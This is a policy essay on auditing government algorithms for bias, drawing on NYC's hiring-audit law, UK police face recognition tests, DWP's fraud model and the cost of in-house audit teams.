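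Some employers seem to be hiding results. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues also know of one employer that took down an audit with ratios below 0.8, though it may have stopped using the tool. A lawyer could well advise a client to keep a bad result private, because a discrimination case built on the employer's own published figures could cost far more than the maximum fine, which is $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, for one continuing violation.

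### What the posted audits measured

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) covered a larger set of 116 audits in 44 reports published up to November 2024, and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and is included in the 53% if any one of them is below 0.8.

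So auditors whose clients paid them did put unfavourable numbers in writing. This is some evidence that New York's audits are less corrupt than Gujarat's were. But New York has no equivalent of the engineering colleges, so nobody knows how many of the favourable numbers are right. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide how to get access to the system, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

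The rules allow "test data" when an employer has too few real records, and some auditors have filled the gap with scores from a random number generator. Such scores have no connection to the tool, and with enough of them every group will do about equally well. Other auditors pooled records from several employers that use the same product. That can be sensible for small employers, but a reader often can't tell whether any of the records came from the employer that posted the audit, so a city agency could rely on a pooled audit and learn almost nothing about its own applicants.

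Missing data are a more common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the auditor left them out of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues worked out that if the tool selects *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and another *x* applicants are of unknown group, the group's true selection rate lies between *s*/(*n* + *x*) and (*s* + *x*)/(*n* + *x*). Suppose that in the earlier example another 50 applicants hadn't stated their sex. If all 50 were women whom the tool rejected, the women's rate would fall to 40 in 150 and their impact ratio to 0.53. If all were women whom it shortlisted, the ratio would be 1.2.

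On that worst-case assumption, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme, and the figure falls to 28% if applicants whose group is unknown have the same mix of groups as the rest. Even so, one auditor gave tools a "pass" in audits where the group was unknown for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool on anything.

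### When the city checked the audits

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, reviewed its work in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's account of the review, the department had examined 32 posted audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. Harmalkar reports in *CM Won Introduces AI Oversight Bill*, a local news article on a proposed city office for AI complaints, that more than half of the audits had potential problems.

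These were the employers that had posted something, so they had at least tried to comply. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential problems concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Their firm, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection. The city declined to commit to investigating all of the potential problems, and nobody has established how many were violations.

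The department did not use its formal workbook for reviewing audits or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. It relied mainly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff tested the city's 311 hotline, 75% of their calls never reached the department, and an operator told one caller to complain to the employer. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had kept it to a mainly complaint-driven approach. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but would not commit to looking for violators without a complaint.

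The Comptroller's review resembled a backcheck, but it covered documents rather than the tools. It shows that a mandatory audit offers little protection when the officials who receive it don't examine it closely.

### Assessors who whispered to the regulator

The US federal government uses a similar arrangement for cloud computing, including the cloud-based AI tools that agencies now buy. A company that wants to sell a cloud service hires an outside assessor to check its security, and a small federal office called FedRAMP reviews the results. In 2026 ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, reported on FedRAMP's review of GCC High, a Microsoft service for sensitive government data.

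Microsoft hired two assessors in turn, Coalfire and Kratos. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both privately told FedRAMP in 2020 that getting enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment was "difficult to impossible". Both recommended the service anyway. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it confidentially whatever they were unwilling to tell clients or put in official reports, so it evidently knew that payment could distort those reports. FedRAMP approved the service in late 2024 with its own questions still unresolved, largely because agencies across Washington were already using it.

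The account of what the assessors said comes from one unnamed former official. Kratos denies it and stands by its assessment, Coalfire declined to answer questions, and Microsoft says it supplied comprehensive documentation. The private channel is stronger evidence that assessors could not safely write what they thought, because FedRAMP would not otherwise have needed one.

### Can professional discipline do the job?

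The General Services Administration, which houses FedRAMP, told ProPublica that the system creates no inherent conflict for professional auditors who meet ethical and contractual expectations. The argument for this view is serious. Accreditation keeps out incompetent auditors, legal liability makes a false report expensive, and an auditor with many clients has a reputation to protect.

In Gujarat, the regulator could withdraw any auditor's accreditation, but this threat meant little while nobody re-measured anything. Liability has worked best where somebody has the power to investigate. Since 2002, a separate body has been able to investigate and fine the auditors of American public companies, although the companies still hire them. Local Law 144 has nothing comparable for bias auditors. It fines employers and gives job seekers no right to sue.

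Reputation is the strongest part of the argument, and Duflo and colleagues accept some of it. They expect a market with a few large auditors to produce better work than one with many small ones, and they cite evidence that even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy earned somewhat higher fees. New York's market is fairly concentrated, with three firms producing over half of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found. But repeat business can push an auditor towards leniency. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit rating agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. Their ratings of the same company differed more when the first agency had more business at stake. A reputation for accuracy protects the public only if the people choosing the auditor want accuracy, and a vendor trying to close a sale may not.

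### Features that restore independence

A regulator, or a group of agencies that buy similar systems, could set up a better market with these rules:

1. **Someone other than the vendor assigns the auditor**, preferably at random from a list of qualified firms, and for long enough to learn the system.
2. **The fee is fixed in advance and comes from a common fund.** Vendors can still bear the cost through a levy, as long as none of them can hold back payment over a bad result. The fee has to cover the real work.
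3. **A second team repeats a random sample of audits without warning.** It should not be competing for the same contracts.
4. **Accurate auditors earn more** or get more assignments, and inaccurate ones lose their place on the list.
5. **The auditor sends the full report straight to the agency**, and a public register keeps a copy. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central register because New York employers often replaced last year's audit with the new one at the same web address.
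6. **A written protocol settles the method before anyone sees results**: which records to use, which groups to compare, and how to report missing data. It should rule out invented scores.
7. **The vendor has to give the auditor access.** Galdón-Clavell's team audited the hiring system of Barcelona's public employment agency, and neither the team nor the agency could obtain the vendor's matching logic or its own fairness tests.

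Only the first four have experimental support, and they were tested only together. The others are meant to address failures in New York and Barcelona, and are plausible but untested. All of them cost money, but Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the Gujarat reform cost $1,300 per factory and produced $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

A single agency can't build a market, but it can hire the auditor itself, so the vendor no longer controls who is chosen or what they are paid. The agency can also refuse to buy a product that does badly in the audit, a penalty that New York's law lacks. Gujarat's factories cleaned up where an honest report was likely to bring a penalty, and a vendor that could lose the sale has a similar reason to fix its product.

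## Choosing who should do the audit

An agency that hires its own auditor stops the vendor from picking a lenient one, but hiring is only one option. The county benefits office could test its claim-scoring system with its own staff, or ask an office that serves many agencies to test it. It could leave the audit to a national audit institution, such as GAO in the United States or the National Audit Office (NAO) in Britain, or to a government laboratory that tests products. It could also accept the vendor's own test.

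| Who tests | Independence | Access | Knowledge of local use | Skill | Cost to the agency | Continuity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team in the buying agency | From the vendor, not from the agency | Case records at once; vendor's records if the contract allows | Best | Hard to build in a small agency | High and fixed | Best, while staff stay |
| Office shared across agencies | From the vendor, partly from the agency | Needs an agreement with each agency | Fair | Good, since it sees many systems | Shared | Good |
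| National audit institution | Strongest | Strong powers over agencies, weaker over vendors | Limited | Strong in auditing, mixed in statistics | Little beyond staff time | Occasional |
| Government test laboratory | From the vendor; the agency may control publication | The product, rarely the case records | Weak | Strongest, for products it covers | Low if it already tests the product | Good across versions |
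| Outside auditor hired by the agency | From the vendor, but the agency pays | Whatever the contract provides | Weak at first | Varies, and the agency must judge it | Moderate to high per audit | Ends with the contract |
| Vendor | None | Full for the product, little for local cases | Weak | Strong on its own product | Low | As long as it suits the vendor |

These ratings are rough, and a good contract can improve several of them. But a trade-off between independence and knowledge is hard to avoid, because the testers who best understand an agency's cases and how its staff use the software tend to work for the agency.

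Britain's National Audit Office (NAO) is at the independent end of the range of possible auditors. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most of the country's benefits, disclosed in its 2021–22 accounts that it was trying out machine learning to detect fraud, and an NAO report confirmed this. Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments* describes this as probably the first confirmation that the department used machine learning this way. A later NAO report, summarised in UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*, disclosed that DWP was analysing fairness weekly because of some evidence of bias involving older claimants. The NAO can publicise a system like this, but it audits the whole of central government and can't recalculate one model's error rates every month.

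A shared office can repeat audits more often. Britain is setting up one for the police, Police.AI, with £115 million over its first three years and a planned public register of the AI that forces use, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. It has no track record yet. It may also have a conflict of interest, since its director has publicly promoted face recognition as a proven tool, and an office that encourages agencies to adopt AI will find it awkward to report that the AI treats people unequally.

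The quality of an outside audit still depends on the agency that hires the auditor. If the agency can't tell a thorough proposal from a thin one, it may well choose the thin one because it costs less.

### What government laboratories can measure

Governments have done their most extensive bias testing on face recognition. NIST, the US standards institute, runs developers' algorithms on its own collections of photographs. Its 2019 study tested nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, using more than 18 million images of more than 8 million people. NIST found that most performed differently across demographic groups, though the size of the difference varied by algorithm. It keeps a table of these differences by age, sex and race, dated March 2025 in its *FRTE Demographics*. An agency can consult the table for free before buying.

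The agency still has to check that the version it runs is the version NIST tested. Grother, in NIST slides with data up to 2026, reports broad gains in accuracy and lists the continued use of old algorithms as a risk. British police, for example, use software from the company Cognitec to search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that their version dates from 2020 and that Cognitec has updated the software several times since, with improvements that NIST recorded. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, which bought the software, was still running the old version in 2025.

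The ministry did commission a proper test of it. Britain's national measurement institute, the National Physical Laboratory, reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). Its scientists searched for 401 volunteers, mostly from acting and extras agencies, among roughly 180,000 police photographs, reusing pictures taken in 2022 for an evaluation of another company's software. The volunteer's own picture was in the database for 3,513 searches and absent for another 3,914, where any match was therefore wrong.

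The software gives each possible match a similarity score and returns only those above a threshold. In the table below, a false positive is a search that returns a match even though the person searched for isn't in the database. The person wrongly flagged is the stranger whose custody photograph the search returns.

| Threshold | Right person found | False positives, everyone | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
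|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, searches for Black women returned a false match about 10% of the time, against 0.1% for white women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.90 there were no false matches, but the software missed about one in twelve of the people it should have found. Whoever sets the threshold therefore decides how much bias there is, and an official can't copy the number from another product. In the laboratory's 2023 test of a different system, false positives disappeared at 0.64, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

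The laboratory could not measure everything that matters. Its photographs were mostly clear, while police often start from a frame of security video. A search of 19 million pictures gives more chances of a false match than a search of 180,000. The test also left out the officers who review the results and might catch errors or make them worse.

### The case for in-house capacity

In-house capacity means that a government has the staff, data access, tools and authority to test an AI system without relying on the vendor's word. This capacity can sit in the buying agency or in an office that several agencies share.

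**Bias depends on local data and use.** In the laboratory's own tests at a threshold of 0.70, when the searches covered each ethnic group and sex equally, Black women made up 37% of the people wrongly returned as the best match, and white men 4%. When the scientists reweighted the searches to resemble police arrest figures, Black women's share fell to 9% and white men's rose to 29%. They concluded that the mix of people searched for can have a larger effect than bias in the algorithm. Only the police know whom they search for and at what threshold.

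Given this premise, somebody inside the agency has to know what records exist and what they mean. The premise doesn't prove that the agency's own staff must do the calculation, since an outsider with the same records could do it.

Systems change after agencies buy them. Police got a new version of the Cognitec search algorithm in 2021. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that Home Office tests the following year found seven times as many correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men. DWP describes retraining as a normal part of maintaining its fraud model. Each change makes the last audit less reliable. An agency could hire an auditor every year, but a vendor can update its product in any month, and someone has to notice the change and decide whether it warrants a new test.

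**A government that hires an outside auditor must still be able to specify and check the audit.** The best evidence comes from other kinds of purchase. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2020) examines US federal contracts for services and works. Because competent offices may get easier contracts, the economists measured the effect of competence using the deaths of certain employees, which change an office's competence for reasons that have little to do with its contracts. They found that greater competence reduced delays, cost overruns and the number of renegotiations. Cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the effect, which is a reason not to hire one statistician to work in isolation.

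Research on highway costs suggests the same. *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (Liscow, Nober and Slattery, 2024) surveyed state transport officials and road builders across the 50 states and compared their answers with project costs. The capacity of the state's transport department and the lack of competition among contractors stood out as factors. In an earlier version, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Procurement and infrastructure costs* (2023), states whose staff had a neutral quality rating paid almost 30% more per mile than states with better-rated staff. According to Brookings' *Why does building and maintaining highways in the US cost so much*, respondents widely agreed that relying on consultants raises costs.

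The highway result is a correlation, and people may rate staff more highly in states where projects go well. Neither study looked at bias. A buyer's competence probably matters at least as much for bias audits, because a poor audit can look much like a good one, while a highway department can at least check that a road was built. But this is an inference from roads and federal services to something quite different.

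Together, the premises make a good case that government should at least have staff who can define the test, obtain the records, rerun part of the work and notice when the system changes. They make a weaker case for doing the whole audit in-house. They concern only government's ability to find bias, so they leave open whether it would admit to what it found.

### When an agency dislikes the answer

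An agency that has bought a system usually wants it to succeed, because its officials have defended the purchase and ministers may have announced the savings. If its own staff find a disparity, the agency can keep the result private, choose a lenient standard or declare the disparity harmless. A critic of in-house auditing can fairly argue that it replaces the vendor's conflict of interest with the agency's, and that the agency's is harder to escape, because claimants can't switch to another benefits office the way a dissatisfied agency can switch vendors.

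Police chiefs learned of the laboratory's findings on the police database in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the order the following month because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that produced a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

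Some of those lost matches must have been useful. But the police figures don't separate correct matches from false ones, which anyone judging the decision would need to know. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only about seven percentage points. The loss in police use may have been much larger, because police work with poorer pictures.

The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the reporters which threshold forces were using. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) puts the rate of correct matches at the operational setting above 99%. In the laboratory's results, the rate reaches 99% only at thresholds of 0.80 and below, which suggests that forces were using a threshold in that range, where the gaps between groups are large.

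The public learned of the bias long after the Home Office did. According to *Police*, a written answer to Parliament by the Home Office minister Jones (2026), the department received initial findings in March 2024 and ministers first heard of the bias in October. The department published the report in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, had heard about the problem only the week before. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called this disappointing given their regular contact. The APCC, which represents the elected commissioners who oversee police forces, concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate safeguards in place".

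The Home Office defends these searches on the grounds that trained officers check every match and treat it as a lead, never as evidence. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the searches. A year later, the police inspectorate found that some investigators didn't know a match was only a lead, and that officers relied too heavily on matches in a small number of cases, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's coverage. Forces can start using a replacement algorithm in 2027, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026).

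Using an independent tester did not prevent any of this. The National Physical Laboratory was skilled and tested carefully, but its client controlled both the threshold and the date of publication. An agency that hires a private auditor normally keeps the same two powers. The objection therefore applies to most of the arrangements in the comparison, but it applies more strongly to in-house teams, because a junior analyst lacks a laboratory's outside reputation and may write a draft that no one outside the department ever sees.

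### Two welfare models

DWP's fraud model screens requests for advances, which are early payments to people waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. If the model flags a request, a caseworker reviews it before the department pays. The department owns and runs the model itself, so the case is a fairly pure test of how an agency judges its own system when there is no vendor to blame.

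In February 2024, staff at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) found statistically significant disparities in an AI fraud detection system for every characteristic they analysed, including age, disability, marital status and nationality, but reported no immediate concerns of unfair treatment, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, got the document only through a freedom of information request. Key details were blacked out, so readers couldn't tell which age groups or nationalities the model picked out.

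DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) is far more open. It covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and compares each group with a reference group on the share of requests the model flagged and the share of those flags that were correct. DWP counts a flag as correct if a caseworker then refused the request. Applicants aged 55 to 65 were 2.80 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, but their flags were 0.58 times as likely to be correct. People who weren't UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to be flagged as UK nationals, and their flags were about equally likely to be correct.

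Together, these two figures allow a comparison of wrongful flags. Let *p* be the share of flags in the 35-to-44 group that were correct. The share of all applicants wrongly flagged was then 2.80 × (1 − 0.58*p*) ÷ (1 − *p*) times as high in the older group, which is more than 2.80 for any *p* above zero. For example, if half the younger group's flags were correct (a hypothetical figure), the share would be about 4 times as high.

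DWP nevertheless concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination, and kept the model running while planning to retrain it. It had some reasonable arguments. Flagged applicants whose requests were approved waited a median of one day longer than others. Caseworkers made the decisions and weren't told that the model had sent them a case. The model was about three times as effective as random checks at finding fraud. Fraudsters also lie about their circumstances, so some of the "older applicants" in the data may not be older.

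But a median reveals little about the longest waits, and applicants who need an advance are often short of money. DWP considers a disparity notable if the ratio is outside 0.80 to 1.25, and its results for older applicants are far above that range. Age was also the only legally protected characteristic it measured. Too few flagged applicants had answered its questions about characteristics such as race and religion for it to calculate error rates for those groups. "Minimal concerns" is too favourable a description of results with such a large gap and so much missing data.

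Amsterdam reached a different decision about Smart Check, a model it built to pick out welfare applications for investigation. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw reported in 2025 that the city's early tests showed the model wrongly flagging non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch nationals. Staff reweighted the training data to reduce the gap, then tried the model on real applications in 2023. This time it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation. The city abandoned the project.

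Amsterdam's case shows that an agency can act on bad news about its own system, but the city had an easier choice than DWP. Its model was still in a pilot that was easy to stop, and didn't work well enough to be worth defending. DWP's model was already in service, and the department was crediting it with savings. Amsterdam's decision doesn't show what a city would do with a biased model that also saved a lot of money. The practical lesson is to test a system while it is still easy to stop, and to write down beforehand what result would end the project.

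Essex Police showed the same willingness on a smaller scale. According to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the force had already paused its live face recognition before the regulator's audit, after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks.

### Keeping an in-house audit honest

With a separate reporting line, auditors answer to someone other than the manager whose system they test, such as the agency's head or its audit committee. This costs little, and it might have shortened the seven months between when the Home Office first saw the face recognition findings and when its ministers learned of them. Its limit is that the head of an agency usually wants the system to succeed too.

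A duty to publish is stronger, but an agency can easily satisfy a vague one. After criticism from Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, DWP promised to publish its fairness analyses in its annual report (Public Law Project, *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). In the report that followed, DWP mentioned an analysis and said it raised no immediate concerns, but left out the results, according to Public Law Project's *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*. The full tables came out in July 2025, allowing anyone to use the department's own numbers to dispute its conclusion, which the sentence in the annual report had not. A useful duty would therefore require the agency to publish the rates and case counts for each group, the threshold in use, and the groups it couldn't measure, within a deadline of perhaps three months.

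The usual argument against publication is that fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection. This is partly right, since a table of referral rates by age would give them some idea of which age to claim. But DWP eventually published such a table, so it evidently decided the risk was tolerable. The case for secrecy is stronger for the model's inputs and rules, which an outside reviewer can see in confidence.

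The value of that review depends on what the reviewer can do. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed its inquiry into DWP's model. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) says that the IMA was assured, based on classified information, that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. Even if that is true, a model can flag foreign nationals 2.27 times as often without using nationality, if it uses other facts that tend to go with it. Because the evidence is secret, nobody else can check whether the IMA looked into this.

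A better reviewer could rerun the analysis on the agency's records, publish its own numbers and act on a bad result. Britain plans to create such a body for police technology. The government's November 2026 proposals would require independent testing for bias by age, gender and race, and would let a new watchdog seek a court injunction against a force that broke the rules. This would address the weakness in the face recognition case, where police could keep using the setting they preferred even after they were given careful test results.

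Publication seems the most important of the three remedies, because it lets people outside government see when the other two have failed. The evidence for each remedy is weaker than the evidence from the Gujarat trial.

### A rule for choosing

An agency should pay for a more independent audit when a system can do more harm. If the system drafts meeting notes or routes emails, the vendor's results and a quick check by staff are usually enough. If someone could lose money, a job, a home or their liberty because of it, the agency should control a test on its own cases, publish the results and let an outside body repeat part of the work. Face recognition belongs in the second group because it can lead to wrongful arrests. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented cases in the United States by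 March 2026.

An agency needs enough cases to measure bias on its own. Suppose a system wrongly flags 10% of the correct claims from a small minority group. An agency with 40 such claims a year would expect four false positives but could easily see one or eight by chance. With 4,000, it would expect 400 and would usually see between about 360 and 440. An agency with few cases should pool them with those of other agencies that use the same product in much the same way, or run the system on stored test cases.

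Size decides where the auditors should sit:

- **A large agency with several high-stakes systems** should have its own team, which reports outside the programmes it tests. A national or state auditor should recheck some of its work.
- **A small or medium agency** should use a shared office and keep at least one person who knows the records and can question the findings.
- **An agency with no shared office to turn to** should hire an auditor, preferably together with neighbours that use the same system, and have someone independent of both the auditor and the vendor review the plan before work starts.

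When many agencies buy the same product, a government laboratory should test it first, so each agency only has to check its own settings, cases and staff. The county benefits office probably falls in the middle group. A state office could run the test, a county official who knows the claims could explain the odd results, and the state auditor could repeat a sample of the work every year or two.

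## Staffing and paying for a government audit team

To test the county's claim-scoring system, a state office needs staff and the money to keep paying them, even in years when they find nothing wrong. Governments often agree that they need such staff but don't hire them.

### The smallest workable team

Audit work takes four skills but fewer than four full-time people. A statistician chooses the measures, calculates how many cases the test needs, and judges whether a gap between groups could be due to chance. An engineer gets the records from the agency's databases, runs test cases through the product, and logs which version produced which results so that somebody else can repeat the work. Both should be permanent, full-time staff because the records and the product keep changing.

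The subject expert comes from the programme that uses the system being tested, works with the audit team for perhaps half the week, and is replaced when the team moves on to another system. The team needs this person because a statistician working alone would probably have missed the innocent reasons for the bulk purchases in the food-stamp case. An experienced caseworker also knows which boxes on a form her colleagues fill in carelessly.

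A contract lawyer spends about a day a week writing the vendor's duties into the agreement and dealing with the vendor when it refuses to hand something over.

The tools cost little compared with the salaries. R and Python, the usual programming languages for statistics, are free, and so are packages such as Fairlearn and Aequitas that calculate error rates by group. The team's main expenses for tools are secure storage for case records and a test copy of the vendor's product. The team also needs a set of old cases whose outcomes someone has checked by hand, and an up-to-date list of what the agency has bought.

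None of this helps if the team learns of a purchase only after the agency has signed the contract. A workable rule would bar agencies from signing a contract for a high-stakes system until the team has reported or a deadline has passed, say 30 working days. The agency's head could overrule the team, but only by publishing written reasons. A full veto could easily backfire, because a head who can never overrule the auditors would have a strong incentive to keep purchases away from them or leave their posts empty.

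### When hiring is cheaper than paying a fee

Let *F* be the yearly fixed cost of the team, *v* the extra cost of each audit it does, *P* the fee an outside auditor would charge for the same work, and *n* the number of audits a year. In-house work is cheaper when

*nP* > *F* + *nv*, which means *n* > *F* ÷ (*P* − *v*).

If *v* is as large as *P*, hiring never saves money. The amounts below are illustrative and include benefits and office costs. An agency should replace them with its own pay scale and quotes from bidders.

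| | Full-time posts | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Statistician | 1 | $180,000 |
| Engineer | 1 | $200,000 |
| Subject expert | ½ | $70,000 |
| Contract lawyer | ¼ | $50,000 |
| Secure computing, software, training | | $50,000 |
| **Total (*F*)** | **2¾** | **$550,000** |

Suppose an in-house team has fixed costs of $550,000 a year and spends another $20,000 per audit on test data, specialist reviewers and an outside recheck, while an outside firm charges $75,000 per audit. Before fixed costs, each in-house audit is $55,000 cheaper, so the team breaks even at 10 audits a year and saves money from the eleventh.

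That comparison slightly favors outside auditors, because an agency that hires them still needs someone to specify and judge their work. If the agency would employ a $180,000 statistician either way, hiring the full team adds $370,000. The next table gives the smallest number of audits a year at which in-house work is cheaper.

| Outside fee per audit | Agency would otherwise employ nobody | Agency would keep a statistician anyway |
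|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | 28 | 19 |
| $75,000 | 11 | 7 |
| $200,000 | 4 | 3 |

The answer depends heavily on the fee and on how many audits the team can do. At about a month per audit, this team could finish perhaps a dozen a year, so it could never reach the numbers in the top row. At full capacity, each audit would cost about $66,000, and an outside firm that did equally good work for less would be the better buy. But a low fee can reflect worse work. Gujarat's pollution auditors were cheap partly because some of them weren't taking the readings.

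A small county with two systems to audit each year would pay $150,000 in outside fees or $590,000 for its own team. If six such counties shared a team, each would pay about $132,000. That saves each county only about $18,000, which a few weeks of legal work on data-sharing agreements could use up. The saving grows if several counties use the same product, because the team has to learn it only once. Even without a saving, the shared team would still be available when the vendor updates its product.

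The formula can be applied to New York City, whose agencies must report each year on tools that use machine learning or predictive analytics in decisions affecting the public. They listed 86 tools at 19 agencies for 2025, up from 31 tools at 11 agencies in 2022, according to Vital City's *AI and the City* (2026). Even if every agency audited every tool every year, the average agency, with between four and five tools, would fall short of break-even at a $75,000 fee, while the city as a whole would easily exceed it. On these numbers, one office for the city makes more financial sense than 19 small teams.

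### Why the posts stay empty

Pay is the most familiar obstacle. Government pay scales set a salary range for each job title, and a statistician with a better offer from a vendor can't negotiate a salary above it. The main federal scale was capped at $195,200 in 2025. Consulting fees aren't limited by the pay scale, so an agency that can't offer a statistician $220,000 can pay a firm considerably more than that for the same person's time.

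Hiring rules add delay. New York's civil service law generally requires an agency to choose from the three highest exam scorers who want the job. This protects the public from patronage, but someone has to write a suitable exam first, and a general test for computer staff won't identify people who can estimate a false negative rate. The city seems to know it has a recruitment problem. On the day it voted for an AI oversight office, the New York City Council (2025) also passed two bills to advertise the city's civil service exams, one aimed at students and recent graduates of the city's university.

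Governments tend to fund purchases more readily than the people who check them. The money for a new system comes with the project, and a department lobbies for it, while auditors' salaries must be renewed every year and few people defend them. New York spent $100 million on MyCity, an online portal for city services, and its technology office then asked for another $81 million. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that the city had managed both the project and its contracts poorly. One percent of the first $100 million would have paid for six auditors for about ten months, at the illustrative $200,000 a year per post.

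Legislators can also give an agency new duties without funding the staff to carry them out. In March 2026 the city's consumer and worker protection department said it needed 34 more staff to enforce a new law on how apps remove workers and 170 to enforce another. The mayor's budget then included none of them, according to Streetsblog NYC's *Mamdani's Regulatory War on Delivery Apps Under Threat Amid Budget Crunch* (2026), and an official testified that the department couldn't even put up a web page for complaints. State reviewers had called the same department's enforcement of the hiring-audit law "ineffective", as quoted by DLA Piper. The mayor's office later promised the department 180 more positions over three years, according to Documented's *Mamdani’s Executive Budget Increases Funding for Worker Protection Agency*. Unfunded duties can get money eventually, and rallies like those the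 delivery workers held outside city hall help. People whom a risk score has wrongly flagged don't hold such rallies because they rarely know about the error.

An audit team struggles to show what it has saved. The budget office sees $550,000 go out every year, but if the team talks the county out of a bad system, the accounts don't show the lawsuits avoided or the claimants who kept their rent money. Those costs become visible only where there was no audit, as with the legal fees Houston's school district paid over its teacher scores. A team can partly address this by recording each change it causes, such as a withdrawn bid, a new threshold or a repaired model, and the number of people affected.

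Vendors seldom need to defeat an audit law, because they can get most of what they want from its definitions, deadlines and exemptions. New York's hiring law, which defines a covered tool narrowly, shows how much the wording matters. In 2017 a council member, James Vacca, proposed that city agencies publish the source code of their automated systems and let people test it. After objections over security and trade secrets, the Council passed a law that set up a task force instead. City officials had their own reasons to dislike the bill, so vendors were not solely responsible for the retreat.

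Finally, officials are in a hurry because an agency's head gets credit for launching a tool this year, while any harm may surface under a successor. Rules therefore fall behind. In late August 2026, New York's public schools still hadn't released their guidance on how students and teachers could use AI, though classes were due to start on September 10.

### New York City's GUARD Act

New York City has made the most explicit recent attempt to overcome these obstacles. On November 25, 2025, its Council passed three bills known collectively as the GUARD Act (Guaranteeing Unbiased AI Regulation and Disclosure). The main bill passed 48 to 0, according to intro.nyc's *NYC Council Introduction 199* (2024). The three bills became Local Laws 188, 193 and 195 of 2025.

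It was at least the city's third try in six years, according to Route Fifty's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI*. The task force created by Vacca's bill took almost a year to hold a public meeting and 18 months to report. Mayor Bill de Blasio created the post of algorithms management and policy officer on its advice, and the next mayor, Eric Adams, cut the post in 2022. Adams's technology office then published an action plan with 37 goals. In 2025 the office said it had "addressed" 35 of them but did not make clear which it had finished.

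The first of the new laws creates an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. It must assess a tool's risks before an agency deploys it, take complaints and comments from the public, carry out "corrective action", and report its results to the mayor and Council. The second law requires the office to write basic standards for how agencies develop, buy and use AI that affects the public, and the third requires it to publish a list of the systems it has assessed.

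On paper, this comes close to the team described above, with two gaps. The Council's summaries don't mention an explicit power to hold up a contract, and a risk assessment before deployment can come after the agency has signed the contract. John Paul Farmer, de Blasio's former chief technology officer, asked whether the office would be part of the city's approval processes.

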